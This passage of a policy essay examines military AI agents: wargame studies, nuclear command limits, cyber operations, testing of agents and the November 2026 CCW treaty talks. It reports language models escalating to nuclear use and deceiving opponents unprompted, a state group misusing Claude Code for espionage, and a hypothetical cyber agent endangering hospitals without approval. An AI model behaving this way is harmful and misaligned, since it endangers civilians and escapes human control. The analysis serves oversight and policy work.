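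### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games against one another. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

No model in the study ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, according to a summary in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper from the German think tank cep. The models also deceived their opponents without being told to. The conflict escalated faster when each side found the other's threats credible, whereas deterrence theory predicts that credible threats make both sides more careful.

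Payne's models sometimes reduced the level of violence, although they never conceded, so Küsters and Conradie overstate when they write that such models consistently choose escalation over restraint.

An earlier study supports the same conclusion. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five older models, including GPT-4, run eight imaginary countries, with ten runs per model in each of three scenarios. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons.

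### Whether a simulation predicts real advice

Payne designed the games around acute confrontations and decided which moves were available, so the 95 per cent figure does not mean that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in 95 per cent of crises. Another designer could write milder crises and get a much lower rate. The figure would be easier to interpret if experienced officials had played the same games. Most of the escalation would come from the game if the officials used tactical weapons 90 per cent of the time, whereas a rate of 10 per cent would make the models look far more dangerous.

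The models also played leaders, while armed forces are more likely to use them as advisers. A model that orders a strike when told to win might give a cautious briefing when asked to list the options. It may also treat the exercise as fiction, and act more or less aggressively with real warning data. Developers have since replaced all three of Payne's models with newer ones, which may play differently.

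The experiments are better evidence that general-purpose models do not automatically develop restraint in high-stakes situations. Küsters and Conradie draw this conclusion while accepting that critics can dispute how far the results apply outside a simulation. A handful of games is enough to support the conclusion, so a government that wants a model to advise its leader would have to show that the particular model exercises restraint.

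Researchers could test an agent's advice directly by giving teams of former officials the same crisis, with half the teams briefed by human staff and half by the agent. They could count how often each briefing included waiting as an option and how often the teams chose it. They should also repeat the test with small changes of wording. If replacing "your rival" with "the other side" changed the agent's recommendation from delay to attack, its advice would be useless, however sensible it sounded.

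### A ban on launch and limits on the earlier steps

These sources support a permanent ban on letting AI authorise or initiate the use of nuclear weapons. China, France, Britain and the United States have already promised to keep the decision under human control, so a binding rule would restrict little that they say they want to do. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) predicts that rivalry and uneven commitments will limit progress, which affects the chances of agreement more than the merits of the rule.

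The evidence supports limits on the use of agents for warning and advice. Officers should receive reports from at least two kinds of sensor by routes that no agent has altered, and a person should tell the leader what those reports show. LLM-based agents should not rank responses for a leader during a crisis until trials show that they keep peaceful options under consideration. Planning needs fewer limits, because agents could help in peacetime if officers approved the final plan and the software could not change it afterwards.

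### Attacking another country's network

An offensive cyber operation means breaking into someone else's computers to spy, disrupt or destroy. Internal documents show that the US Army wants AI agents for this work. Such an agent would find and exploit weaknesses across many networks, choosing its route as it learned what each network contained.

Suppose a commander approves the use of an AI agent to disable an enemy's air-defence radars for an hour. The agent discovers that the company that maintains the radars also maintains the computers of several hospitals. It could reach the radars through that company, but a mistake might shut down an intensive care unit. If the agent takes that route, it will have decided to put the hospitals' patients at risk without the commander's approval.

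Software can cross a continent in seconds, while a drone has a limited range. A computer's address also may not reveal who depends on it, whereas drone operators can see on a map where houses stand. In 2017, Russian military intelligence released malicious software called NotPetya against Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. American officials estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

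NotPetya contained no AI agent, so a ban on agents would not have stopped it. An agent that identified each computer before acting might have spared most of the victims. But an agent could also misidentify a computer, or go through a hospital's network because that was the quickest way to its goal.

Cyber operations can be less grave than strikes because technicians can often restore data and restart computers, so the case for banning them outright is weaker than for nuclear launch. Lawyers also disagree about whether an operation that disables a system without physically damaging it is an "attack" under IHL, so a rule limited to "attacks" might not cover such operations.

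People can approve the most important steps in a cyber operation, though requiring approval for every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent, which may take thousands of steps in an hour. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at roughly four to six important decisions in each campaign. Although this was espionage, it shows that a fast operation can still stop for a person to decide, but not whether those decisions were careful.

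### Defending one's own network

Defenders have a better argument for letting software act first, because the attacker determines how quickly they must respond. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of an electricity grid, where a defence system may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent failures from spreading. The procedures that regulators expect take minutes or longer, a mismatch the paper calls the "governance latency gap".

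Most systems in use today follow fixed rules. Yazdinejad and colleagues say that agents that choose their own responses without real-time human approval are largely conceptual or at an early stage. In their grid scenario, a system detects commands that look malicious and, within milliseconds, cuts off part of the network, reroutes traffic and blocks suspicious outside connections. It needs a person's authorisation to operate physical switches or change the logic of the relays that protect the equipment.

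Even these measures can affect other people. Blocking traffic may disrupt a neighbouring operator, possibly across a border, before anyone there knows what has happened. Investigators may later find no one who made the decision. Yazdinejad and colleagues therefore want people to set the system's limits in advance and define the thresholds at which a human must intervene. They also call for auditable records and coordination across borders.

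An operation described as defence can still be an attack. If an agent disconnects its operator's server, the disruption mostly affects the operator, but if it shuts down the apparent source of an attack, it may disable a clinic's computer that the attacker has taken over. A rule should therefore depend on whose system the agent changes, whatever its operators call the operation.

### What the six agencies recommend

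The joint guidance on agentic AI comes from the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one cybersecurity agency each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Digital Watch, the agencies want agents used mainly for low-risk tasks and human approval required for high-impact actions. They also advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, isolate them, monitor them continuously and restrict their access.

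The agencies sort the risks into five categories: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Privileges are especially relevant here because an agent that misunderstands its task can do limited harm if it can only read a maintenance log, but with administrator access it could shut down the system it was supposed to protect.

The guidance is for organisations that adopt agents and does not cover attacks on an enemy. But if people should approve high-impact actions on a network they own and understand, as the guidance recommends, the case for approval is at least as strong on a foreign network they have only partly mapped.

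### Limits for cyber agents, with two exceptions

The sources support ordinary security limits on AI that defends one's own network, but not a special military prohibition. The defender knows the system, can test responses beforehand and may not have time to ask for human approval.

Offensive agents need stricter limits. A person should approve which networks the agent may enter and what effect it may have, and should decide again before it moves from gathering information to disrupting anything. Ordinary code should stop it from leaving the approved networks. An attacker usually chooses when to begin, so lack of time rarely justifies skipping these decisions. If defenders discover the agent and it has to improvise or withdraw, it should withdraw. The commander may lose months of work, but civilians should not be put at risk to save it.

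Two uses should be prohibited. One is an offensive agent that can spread to new systems without limits its users can enforce, because nobody can assess the harm in advance. The other is an agent that can enter another state's nuclear command systems without a human ordering it to. Such an intrusion might be accidental, especially where nuclear and conventional forces share communications, but the other government could still take it for preparation for a first strike. Its leader might have only minutes to decide whether an attack was coming.

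## The case for permitting these uses under existing law

Governments that have the technology are the least willing to accept new prohibitions, although several have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launch. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and only about a dozen against it, according to Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel. India favours binding arms-control treaties in principle but has told other states that this one needs much more work before negotiations can start.

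These governments argue that existing law, accountable commanders and good testing can deal with the dangers better than a ban. None of them argues that machines should take over responsibility for killing. Most of their writing is about autonomous weapons, but their argument applies even more easily to agents that only advise, because a person still gives the order.

### Whether existing law already forbids the bad uses

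The legal argument has four steps:

1. IHL governs every attack, whatever technology the attacker uses.
2. An attack that breaks the rules on distinction, proportionality or precautions is therefore already unlawful, even if an agent planned it or carried it out.
3. A new ban on such attacks would add nothing.
4. A wider ban would forbid attacks that comply with the law.

Hardly anyone disputes that existing international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) describes the existing rules as "technology neutral". The Russian Federation (2024) goes further, holding that the law "does not need to be adapted" to these weapons. India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) would regulate a system's use and effects but not the underlying technology. India does support prohibiting the use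 of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but on this argument such use is already illegal.

Israel made the most careful version of this argument in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. The submission separated the rules of IHL, such as the ban on attacking civilians, from ideas that may help people follow those rules, such as control, predictability and reliability. Israel found "no requirement under international law that refers to 'human control'". It also objected to judging a weapon by its capabilities alone. A drone that attacks any large vehicle would endanger civilians in a town, but it might be lawful in a desert where the only vehicles belong to an enemy tank brigade. This is a good reason to regulate how and where forces use a weapon before banning it altogether.

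Campaigners accept part of the argument too. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the first five paragraphs of the draft prohibitions largely repeat existing IHL. It wanted stronger prohibitions, but an opponent of a treaty could equally conclude that the repetition is unnecessary.

However, general rules can leave much open. Suppose two commanders use the same agent to find rocket launchers in the same district. One attacks when the agent is 70 per cent sure and the other waits for 95 per cent. Both say they did everything feasible to verify the target, and IHL gives no figure for deciding which of them was right. By the time a court decides, the whole army may be using 70 per cent. A specific rule would settle the question before anyone attacked.

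The Carnegie Endowment (2024), explaining India's position, uses blinding lasers to illustrate the principle that IHL regulates effects, not technology. But in the early 1990s governments disagreed about whether the older rule against unnecessary suffering covered these lasers, and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers settled the question for the states that joined it. The example therefore shows why a general rule may need a specific one as well.

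Opponents of a treaty also rely on legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its members to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law. That check could miss many agents, because a government may decide that software which ranks targets for an officer is not a weapon and skip the review. In its December text, the GGE on LAWS asked states to review weapons before deployment and singled out later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. But an agent with a lasting memory can change its behaviour without anybody modifying it.

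Russia has told the UN that faithful implementation of existing law can address concerns about AI in weapons. Meanwhile, according to *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, the US Military Academy's law-of-war centre, Russian forces in Ukraine have used small drones to hunt civilians. Some of those drones trail a fibre-optic cable, so a pilot can see the victim and call off the attack up to the last moment. Existing law forbids these killings, but neither the law nor human control prevented them. The same pilots would probably have ignored a new treaty too.

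The legal argument therefore works against a ban that only repeats the law, but is much weaker against a rule that would make the law more precise, such as one on what a commander must know before relying on an agent. Opinion is divided even in India, where an article listed by MP-IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, calls a blanket ban premature but argues that fully autonomous weapons need new rules.

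### What military necessity allows

Israel and India both value the CCW as a forum that balances "military necessity" with humanitarian considerations. The phrase has a narrow meaning in the law of war. Francis Lieber, who wrote the Union army's code of conduct in the American Civil War, defined it in 1863 as measures indispensable for winning the war and also lawful. Modern definitions keep both conditions.

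Destroying a launcher that is firing at a town meets the law's requirements. Burning a farmer's barn out of anger does not, because the burning serves no military purpose. Bombing the farmhouse to frighten the launcher's crew into leaving would also be illegal, even if it worked, because the law forbids attacks on civilians.

Some rules contain an exception for military necessity. The Fourth Geneva Convention, for example, lets an occupying army destroy private property if military operations make that absolutely necessary. The rule against attacking civilians has no such exception. The states that wrote it had already taken military needs into account, so a commander cannot invoke those needs again as a reason to break it. German generals tried this defence after the Second World War, but in the *Hostages* case of 1948, American judges at Nuremberg rejected it and held that armies must obey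 the rules even if they lose a battle or the war as a result.

An officer who skips a check because an agent makes a faster strike possible cannot plead necessity. Urgency does affect which precautions are feasible, but the rule on precautions already accounts for that.

Governments often use "necessity" to mean that they must have agents because their rivals will. This strategic argument concerns what to buy and which treaties to sign. It may be correct, and a government can lawfully act on it as long as no treaty forbids the system, but it cannot make an unlawful strike lawful. Military usefulness does not rule out a ban either, because states have given up useful weapons before, including anti-personnel mines.

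### Human approval at machine speed

Suppose a warship's radar detects six missiles 27 kilometres away, all skimming the sea at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 90 seconds. If an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each interception, the sixth approval comes as the sixth missile hits. The officer's approval also does little to prevent mistakes, since not much else flies at a warship so low and so fast. Requiring a person to approve every shot here would get the crew killed without protecting anyone else.

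Cases like this support the American view that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the American delegation in Geneva refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The article adds that a rigid standard could force operators to control systems manually all the time, slowing responses to fast-moving threats.

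Jamming is a second reason to permit attacks without human approval. The Cipher Brief points out that an autonomous aircraft doesn't need a radio link, which an enemy could jam or spoof. If a remote pilot has to approve an attack but loses the video feed, the aircraft has to turn back or act alone.

These are good arguments for automatic missile defence, but almost nobody proposes to ban it. The ICRC's proposals would not prohibit a ship's automatic defences, and the GGE's December text does not require constant manual control. In the Lieber Institute's own example of American practice, a destroyer in the Red Sea launches a munition that uses AI to identify and track a suspected hostile vessel, but the operator still has to exercise judgment before authorising the attack.

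Missile defence is also a poor comparison for LLM-based agents. Ships use fixed rules and specialised software to shoot down missiles partly because these react almost at once. A language model that reads reports, makes a plan and calls several tools usually takes seconds or minutes, so it would be poorly suited to the task.

An agent's speed is more useful earlier in the kill chain, where it can give the commander more time. Suppose a rocket launcher fires on a town and drives away five minutes later. If the staff take six minutes to find it, it has already left, and it can go on attacking the town. If an agent finds it in 20 seconds and a shell needs one minute to reach it, the commander has 3 minutes and 40 seconds to look at the picture, ask what else is nearby and decide. This is probably the best argument for letting agents do data fusion. The commander may see only what the agent selected,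 as Davidovic objects, but without the agent the commander would have no chance to decide, and more people in the town would die.

The time an agent saves has to go to the commander, because nobody's judgment improves if headquarters uses it to approve ten times as many strikes. Jamming also has other solutions in some places. Russian drones on fibre-optic cables keep their pilots in control under heavy jamming, although the cable limits their range. The speed argument is strongest for soldiers under attack who cannot keep a link open, and it does not support an unapproved attack on a building that will still be there in an hour.

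### Whether machines make fewer mistakes

Tired and frightened people kill civilians and their own comrades by mistake. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) notes that even drone pilots far from the fighting suffer from fatigue, distress and mental overload, which slow their reactions and lead to mistakes. If machines made fewer such mistakes, requiring human judgment would lead to more deaths. The Russian Foreign Ministry says it is convinced that suitable weapons can be much more effective than human operators and reduce errors. India expects that greater precision could spare civilians.

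*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives an example from August 2009, when Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and the snipers and a machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were among the wounded.

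Some human errors have causes other than fear and exhaustion. In August 2021, American drone crews followed a white Toyota through Kabul for about eight hours, decided that the driver was preparing a bombing, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation. The people watching had plenty of time but repeatedly interpreted innocent acts as signs of danger.

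Machines have made such mistakes too. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. On the *Vincennes*, by contrast, the crew misjudged the airliner even though the combat system's data were correct. Individual cases like these show that both machines and people can fail, but not how often.

No public study appears to compare people and machines on the same realistic targeting decisions. The available figures measure something else:

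| Evidence | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-identification experiment | 77 per cent accuracy for cadets in practice rounds, 52 per cent for the public | A real AI system looking at the same pictures |
| Lavender in Gaza | A reported error rate of about 10 per cent | The error rate of human analysts judging the same people |
| Waymo's driverless cars | 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable drivers, by the company's own analysis | An enemy, and any decision about whom to attack |
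| Russian short-range drones in Ukraine | 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured in 2025 | How many attacks were mistakes, and what AI contributed |

The Lieber Institute's article on Russia reports that Ukrainian casualties rose by 120 per cent in a year, and cites this as evidence against the claim that AI-assisted weapons improve compliance with the law. The evidence is weak because the number of drones also grew enormously and pilots deliberately attacked many of the victims, and a more accurate drone will kill more civilians if its pilot is targeting them.

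Critics also overstate their case. The GCSP (2024), a security-policy centre in Geneva, told the GGE that "clear evidence" from current conflicts shows AI-enabled targeting does not reduce civilian casualties. A high death toll in one war cannot establish this, because nobody knows how many civilians the same army would have killed without the software.

A useful trial would give the same recorded cases, with known right answers, to officers working alone, an agent working alone, and officers working with the agent. The cases should include some surrendering soldiers and civilian vehicles that look military. The researchers should test the officers both tired and rested, and have an opposing team try to deceive all three groups. They should publish each group's wrongful attacks and missed lawful targets, because an agent could avoid all wrongful attacks by never firing.

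An agent that outperforms a tired officer may still do worse than the officer and agent working together. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009, but opposes letting a machine decide in close combat and would allow autonomy mainly in uncluttered settings, such as high altitude or the open ocean. This one case can't support the general claim that AI can never replace a person's judgment on a crowded street. It does suggest that an agent's most promising role is to give a platoon leader reasons not to shoot.

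Even a favourable result would not prove that agents spare civilians overall, because an agent that halves the error rate but quadruples the number of attacks doubles the number of wrongful attacks. Anyone who defends these uses on the grounds that agents make fewer errors therefore also needs to limit the number of attacks, or at least show that the extra attacks shorten the war.

If an agent proved more accurate at a particular task, people who still objected on grounds of responsibility or dignity would have to say how many additional deaths they would accept.

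### Rivals who would ignore a ban

The argument about competition depends on three claims: agents give an army a large advantage, a rival would keep using them despite a ban, and nobody could detect this in time to respond. If all three are true, a ban weakens only the states that obey it.

According to the Lieber Institute's article on the United States, American diplomats regularly warn that fixed standards would hamper their forces against adversaries who face no such constraints. *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, explains that cheating would be hard to detect because civilian industry already uses the same AI everywhere, so inspectors cannot easily separate military development from ordinary software work. An agent that picks targets may run on the same computers as one that schedules lorries, whereas a missile silo is visible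 from space.

Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, mentions European states that have withdrawn from the landmine ban because of Russian threats. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced their withdrawals in 2025. They all border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Russia never joined the treaty. A small country expecting an invasion makes a serious sacrifice if it gives up a useful weapon that the invader keeps. The same would be true of giving up drones that can still find tanks when the enemy has jammed every radio.

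A treaty can reduce harm even if the strongest military powers stay outside it. The great majority of the landmine treaty's members have stayed in it, and many armies destroyed their mines without waiting for Russia, China or the United States to join. But the countries that left were the ones most likely to fight Russia, so a ban on agents might also fail among the countries most likely to go to war.

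How much a state loses by holding back depends on the use. An army that refuses to let drones hunt tanks without a radio link may lose ground to one that allows it. But if a rival let an AI agent order a nuclear launch, doing the same would add a second machine that could start a war by mistake, without protecting the country. A state would also gain little by copying an agent that nominates the wrong targets, because such an agent wastes munitions and reveals the attacker's position. The rival's use of it may be dangerous, but jamming, decoys and better air defences could be more useful responses than fielding another.

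The basic duties of IHL also do not depend on what the enemy does. A soldier may not shoot prisoners even if the other side does. A government can use the argument about rivals to oppose a new treaty, or to insist that its rivals join first, but not to relax the existing rules on attacks.

The weakest claim of the three is that agents give a large advantage. MP-IDSA describes a loss of tactical advantage for forces that do not adopt autonomy, and an army that finds launchers faster will plausibly destroy more of them. But most published figures are for strikes or minutes saved, and very few measure what the strikes achieved. A government that wants to keep an agent for its advantage should be able to show that the agent performs better than a well-equipped human staff. If the advantage is large, a ban needs reliable verification and the participation of the main rivals, whereas a state can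 hold back alone without much risk if the advantage is small.

### Testing as an alternative to a ban

Supporters of testing agree that untested agents are dangerous, so they propose to measure how each agent behaves, field only the versions that pass, and use them only in the conditions in which they passed. A ban would keep safe versions out of service along with dangerous ones. The American directive on autonomous weapons already requires realistic tests, and India includes testing and certification among the practices it wants states to adopt voluntarily.

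Richard and colleagues have examined in the most detail whether this could work for agents in command and control. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed a dozen experts. They found that the practices rely on eight assumptions about the system under test, and agents weaken all of them. Two of these assumptions are that the system's behaviour stays stable and that testers know its inputs in advance.

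Richard and colleagues base their proposal on what engineers call an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. The claim might be that an agent reliably finds rocket launchers in open country, and the evidence might be 300 trials without a mistake. The case then needs an argument for why those trials resemble the next mission, and they think this is where the case for an agent usually fails.

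The arithmetic shows how much depends on that argument. If an agent had an error rate of 1 per cent, it would get through 300 independent trials without a mistake only about 5 per cent of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

300 perfect trials are good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent, testers would need about 3,000 such trials. But these figures hold only if every trial involves the same agent doing the same kind of task, and an agent with a lasting memory changes over time.

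Long tasks make this harder. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only about 82 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent and it never corrects itself. In practice, an early mistake can make later ones more likely, but a good agent may notice and repair it. Testers therefore have to run the whole task rather than multiply the scores for its steps.

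Richard and colleagues identify seven properties of agents that make results hard to generalise. The table pairs each property with one of the remedies they discuss.

| Property | Why a good result may not carry over | Possible remedy | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory | The agent in service remembers things the tested one did not | Run a frozen copy on the same inputs and compare | A difference does not show which version is right |
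| Flexible goals | It may change its priorities during a mission | Monitor its behaviour for drift | Good adaptation can look the same as drift |
| Growing set of tools | New connections let it do things nobody tested | Retest after a change | The number of combinations grows quickly |
| Open-ended actions | Testers cannot list everything it might do | Use code to block forbidden actions | Code cannot capture a commander's full intent |
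| Choosing its own sources | Testers do not know what it will read | Record where each input came from | The record does not fully prove what caused an error |
| Variation that builds up | Two identical starts can end differently | Repeat each task many times | A good average can hide failures in particular situations |
| Delegation to other agents | Agents that pass alone may fail together | Plant faults and trace how they spread | Methods for testing whole groups are new |

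Testers also have to check how an agent reached its answer. It might find the right truck while ignoring an intercepted call about a hostage, and still pass a test that checks only the final answer. Checking every step takes a lot of work, so developers increasingly use another AI model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised a model judge's false positives by up to 90 per cent. They consider such judges better suited to sorting results than to certifying a system.

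Another method keeps the task and tools the same and changes only the agent's memory. If the agent then chooses a different truck, the memory caused the change. This is close to the trial that could help decide between Wood and Davidovic. To use this method on a system in service, developers would have to record where each memory came from when the agent stored it, which they rarely do.

Groups of agents are even harder to test, because testing each agent separately is not enough. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues describe, an attacker who combined two apparently safe models obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. The experiment did not involve military command, but Zampaglione and colleagues raise the same concern about battle management, where unexpected interactions could distort an agent's pursuit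 of its goal and lead to inaccurate targeting.

Richard and colleagues present these methods as candidates. They did not test them on a military agent, many of the methods come from recent preprints, and classified programmes may already do better than the public documents suggest. They also leave out whether a person can supervise the agent effectively, which they call the largest gap. An agent could therefore pass every proposed test even if its commander did not know what it had set aside.

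Testing is a convincing alternative to a ban for agents with narrow jobs. A force could test an agent that sorts radar tracks over open sea, freeze its memory, limit its tools, and withdraw it when the test results are out of date. Testers cannot yet do the same for an agent that interprets a commander's intent across a whole campaign, so requiring adequate testing would amount to a moratorium on such agents.

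Under a treaty, a government could lift the restriction only by meeting agreed conditions or withdrawing openly, but it can change the conditions in its own testing policy whenever it is in a hurry. The Department of War's waiver board, for example, could drop any of the tests promised for Agent Network that no statute requires.

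## How a prohibition could be written and enforced

A government in a hurry can drop its own testing policy, so people who want firm limits on military agents look for rules that are harder to set aside. States could agree on a treaty or declare a moratorium. A single government could pass a law or restrict what its armed forces buy, and a company could refuse to let armed forces use its model for certain tasks.

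| Form | Agents it would reach | Who could impose it | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons | Those that select and attack targets without a person intervening | The states that join | Add a person who approves each target, or stay out |
| Moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting | Those that nominate or assess targets, even if they control no weapon | Any government, for its own forces | Call the agent's output one piece of evidence among several |
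| National law | Any the legislature chooses | A legislature | Attack targets from an ally's list |
| Procurement rules | Those the armed forces buy | A defence ministry | Build the agent in-house, or waive the rule |
| Company limits | Those that run on the company's model | The company | Switch to another supplier |

### The two-tier treaty and what it leaves out

Support has grown in Geneva for a two-tier treaty, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. One tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with international humanitarian law. The other would set limits and requirements for the rest. States still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

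Suppose an LLM-based agent sends drones to attack vehicles without anyone's approval. If it operates in a crowded town and keeps its memory between missions, a treaty could prohibit it as too unpredictable. If ordinary code limits it to attacking tanks in an evacuated valley for two hours, a treaty could permit it under conditions. But if the same agent gives its list of vehicles to an officer, who approves each attack, neither the prohibition nor the conditions would apply.

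The gap comes from the definition in the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS, which covers a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This excludes agents that fuse intelligence, because they do not engage targets, and agents that recommend targets, because they leave the engagement to a person. The looser wording of September 2026 still excludes both if an operator intervenes before the attack.

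Negotiators have argued at length about these verbs, but for other reasons. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted to keep "identify", partly to stop the talks from spreading to guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra verb could make the definition too narrow. Neither position helps with data fusion, because both keep "engage".

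Drafters could narrow the gap by defining "intervention". For example, a treaty could count an approval only if the officer had seen the original evidence, had time to examine it and was free to refuse. If officers approved an agent's nominations without meeting those conditions, the agent would form part of an autonomous weapon. But the same equipment could then be legal or illegal depending on how busy the night was and how many officers were on shift. States that spent days debating the word "identify" would probably not accept this, so a separate rule for decision-support systems seems more realistic.

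### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what should follow the GGE's report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations on a protocol during 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

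The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, arguing that international law already governs warfare. Russia had not announced a position but had previously resisted a binding agreement. Britain, Germany and France proposed negotiating an instrument without first deciding whether it would be binding. These positions come from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). During the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist.

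Any one of the 128 states could block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank.

| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main parts are in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
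| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", by consensus |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia above all for the loss of the word "negotiate". Løvold's account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed only that some countries had objected to the word, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

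The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it watered down.

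Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, though this is only partly right for the United States, which had asked for five years and a non-binding result and got two years with the legal status undecided. The treaty's supporters gave up more. Thöni still expects the process to work out which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate, but the mandate no longer commits anyone to prohibitions. It also still covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so an agent that only nominates targets will stay outside the mandate unless every party agrees to include it.

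### Getting round the consensus rule

The treaty's supporters can start negotiations without unanimity. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees (at least 65 of the 128 parties), a negotiating conference follows, which states outside the CCW can also attend.

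By the campaign's count in August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, so the proposal would fail if two of them declined and nobody else joined. Some might well decline. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces much of this support to a joint statement by 42 countries in September 2025, which referred to negotiating within the CCW. France and Germany were among the 42, but in November they did not want to commit to a binding result.

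Supporters could also go to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and includes every member state. Its informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025 drew 96 states, many of which welcomed the chance to discuss subjects that get little attention in Geneva, such as use by police. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as the governments behind the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions did.

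If states adopted a treaty by vote, no single state could block it, but opponents could still refuse to join. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with Russia, Israel and the United States among those against and China abstaining. A treaty adopted this way would bind many armies, though perhaps not the ones with the most advanced agents. The states drafting it could choose its scope and include target nomination from the start, which would make the treaty more useful, but fewer states would probably sign it.

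### Separate talks on military AI

The UN has begun to discuss agents that fuse intelligence or recommend targets, but these talks are at a much earlier stage than those on autonomous weapons. In 2024 the General Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons, which suggests that many governments have not yet formed a position. According to Bruun and colleagues, the resulting report of June 2025 lists 11 priorities for future talks, including AI that directly supports combat operations. In the report, Guterres recommended a dedicated process on military AI, open to all states.

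That December the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Companies, academics and campaigners could take part alongside governments. The meeting was for sharing perspectives, so it could not adopt rules.

The other forum is the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The summits cover all military AI, including decision support, but produce political commitments rather than law. They also set up the Global Commission whose red lines came up earlier. Its September 2025 report covers a system's whole life, from design onwards, and identifies the erosion of human judgment in decisions to use force as a central concern.

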